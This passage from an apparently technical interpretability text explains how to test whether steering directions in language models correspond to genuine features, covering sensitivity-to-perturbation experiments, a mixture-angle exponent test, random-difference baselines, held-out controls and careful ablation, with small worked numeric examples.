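Another approach is to measure how sensitive the model is to a direction, without deciding in advance what the output should be. If a model stores many concepts in superposition, it should suppress small disturbances in most directions and respond more to disturbances in directions that represent concepts.

Early experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B supported this for difference-in-means vectors representing changes from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. Rotating an activation towards one of these vectors changed the later layers at much smaller angles than rotating it towards an SAE decoder direction or a random direction. The SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. But a change from English to Mandarin affects many properties of a text, so a strong response does not show that the vector represents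 a single concept.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a more specific test on six models. They rotated activations towards one direction, another direction, or a mixture of both, and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. They modelled the response to a perturbation v as a function of

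Σ wᵢ|fᵢ · v|ᵖ,

where the fᵢ are candidate directions and the wᵢ are their sensitivities. If p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive, perpendicular directions reaches the threshold at the same angle as either alone. If p is larger, the mixture needs a larger angle, which suggests that the model treats the individual directions as special.

Difference-in-means directions gave a p of about 2.3, while random directions and principal components gave about 2. SAE directions, tested only in Gemma-2-9B, gave a p between these values. Even at p = 2.3 the effect is small, since the sine of the angle required for an even mixture of two directions is 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05, times the sine required for either direction alone. These results do not contradict the early experiments, which measured how soon the model responded rather than how it treated mixtures.

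Neither set of experiments included a difference SAE, although its decoder directions would be natural candidates to test. Sensitivity also cannot identify the concept, so a high p does not show that a direction's label is right. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that interpretable steering alone does not establish that a direction is one of the model's features.

### Controls for a causal claim

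A researcher who wants to claim that a direction is the concept's own, and not only that it steers the model, should test it on held-out pairs, preferably from a source without the same confounds. If a politeness direction came from pairs of emails in which the polite version was longer, the test pairs could include poems, or emails of equal length.

Steering with random directions of equal length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all, but the result depends on how those directions are chosen. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that moving an activation towards another activation also subtracts part of the original, which makes the change in output larger. A fairer baseline adds the difference between two unrelated activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average 30 differences between randomly paired texts, which produces a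 vector built like a difference-in-means vector, but from differences that have no concept in common. For a difference SAE, the closest equivalent would be to train on randomly paired texts and apply the same selection and filtering to its latents.

The researcher should also use the same steering runs to measure concepts other than the target, including fluency and answer length. The researcher should choose these concepts beforehand, because a side effect that nobody planned to measure is easy to overlook.

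Removing a direction can reveal differences that adding it does not. In the three-entry example, politeness changed the activation by (1, 2, 3), and adding (1, 2, 3) or (1, 2, −3) had the same effect on the output. Removing the component along (1, 2, 3) from that change leaves zero, so the politeness disappears, but removing the component along (1, 2, −3) leaves about (1.29, 2.57, 2.14), which makes the output more polite.

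The value that replaces the removed component also matters. Suppose a text without the concept has the activation (40, 3, 0), and the concept's direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The component along this direction is already 24 because of the static offset, so setting it to 0 would disturb the activation even though the concept is absent. A text with the concept at strength 5 has the activation (43, 3, 4) and a component of 29. Setting that component to 24 removes only the concept.

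The model may use a direction even if removing it has no effect, because another component may supply the same information once the direction is gone. Removing the direction at several layers, or together with other directions that predict the concept, would help to show whether another component is compensating or the model never used the direction.
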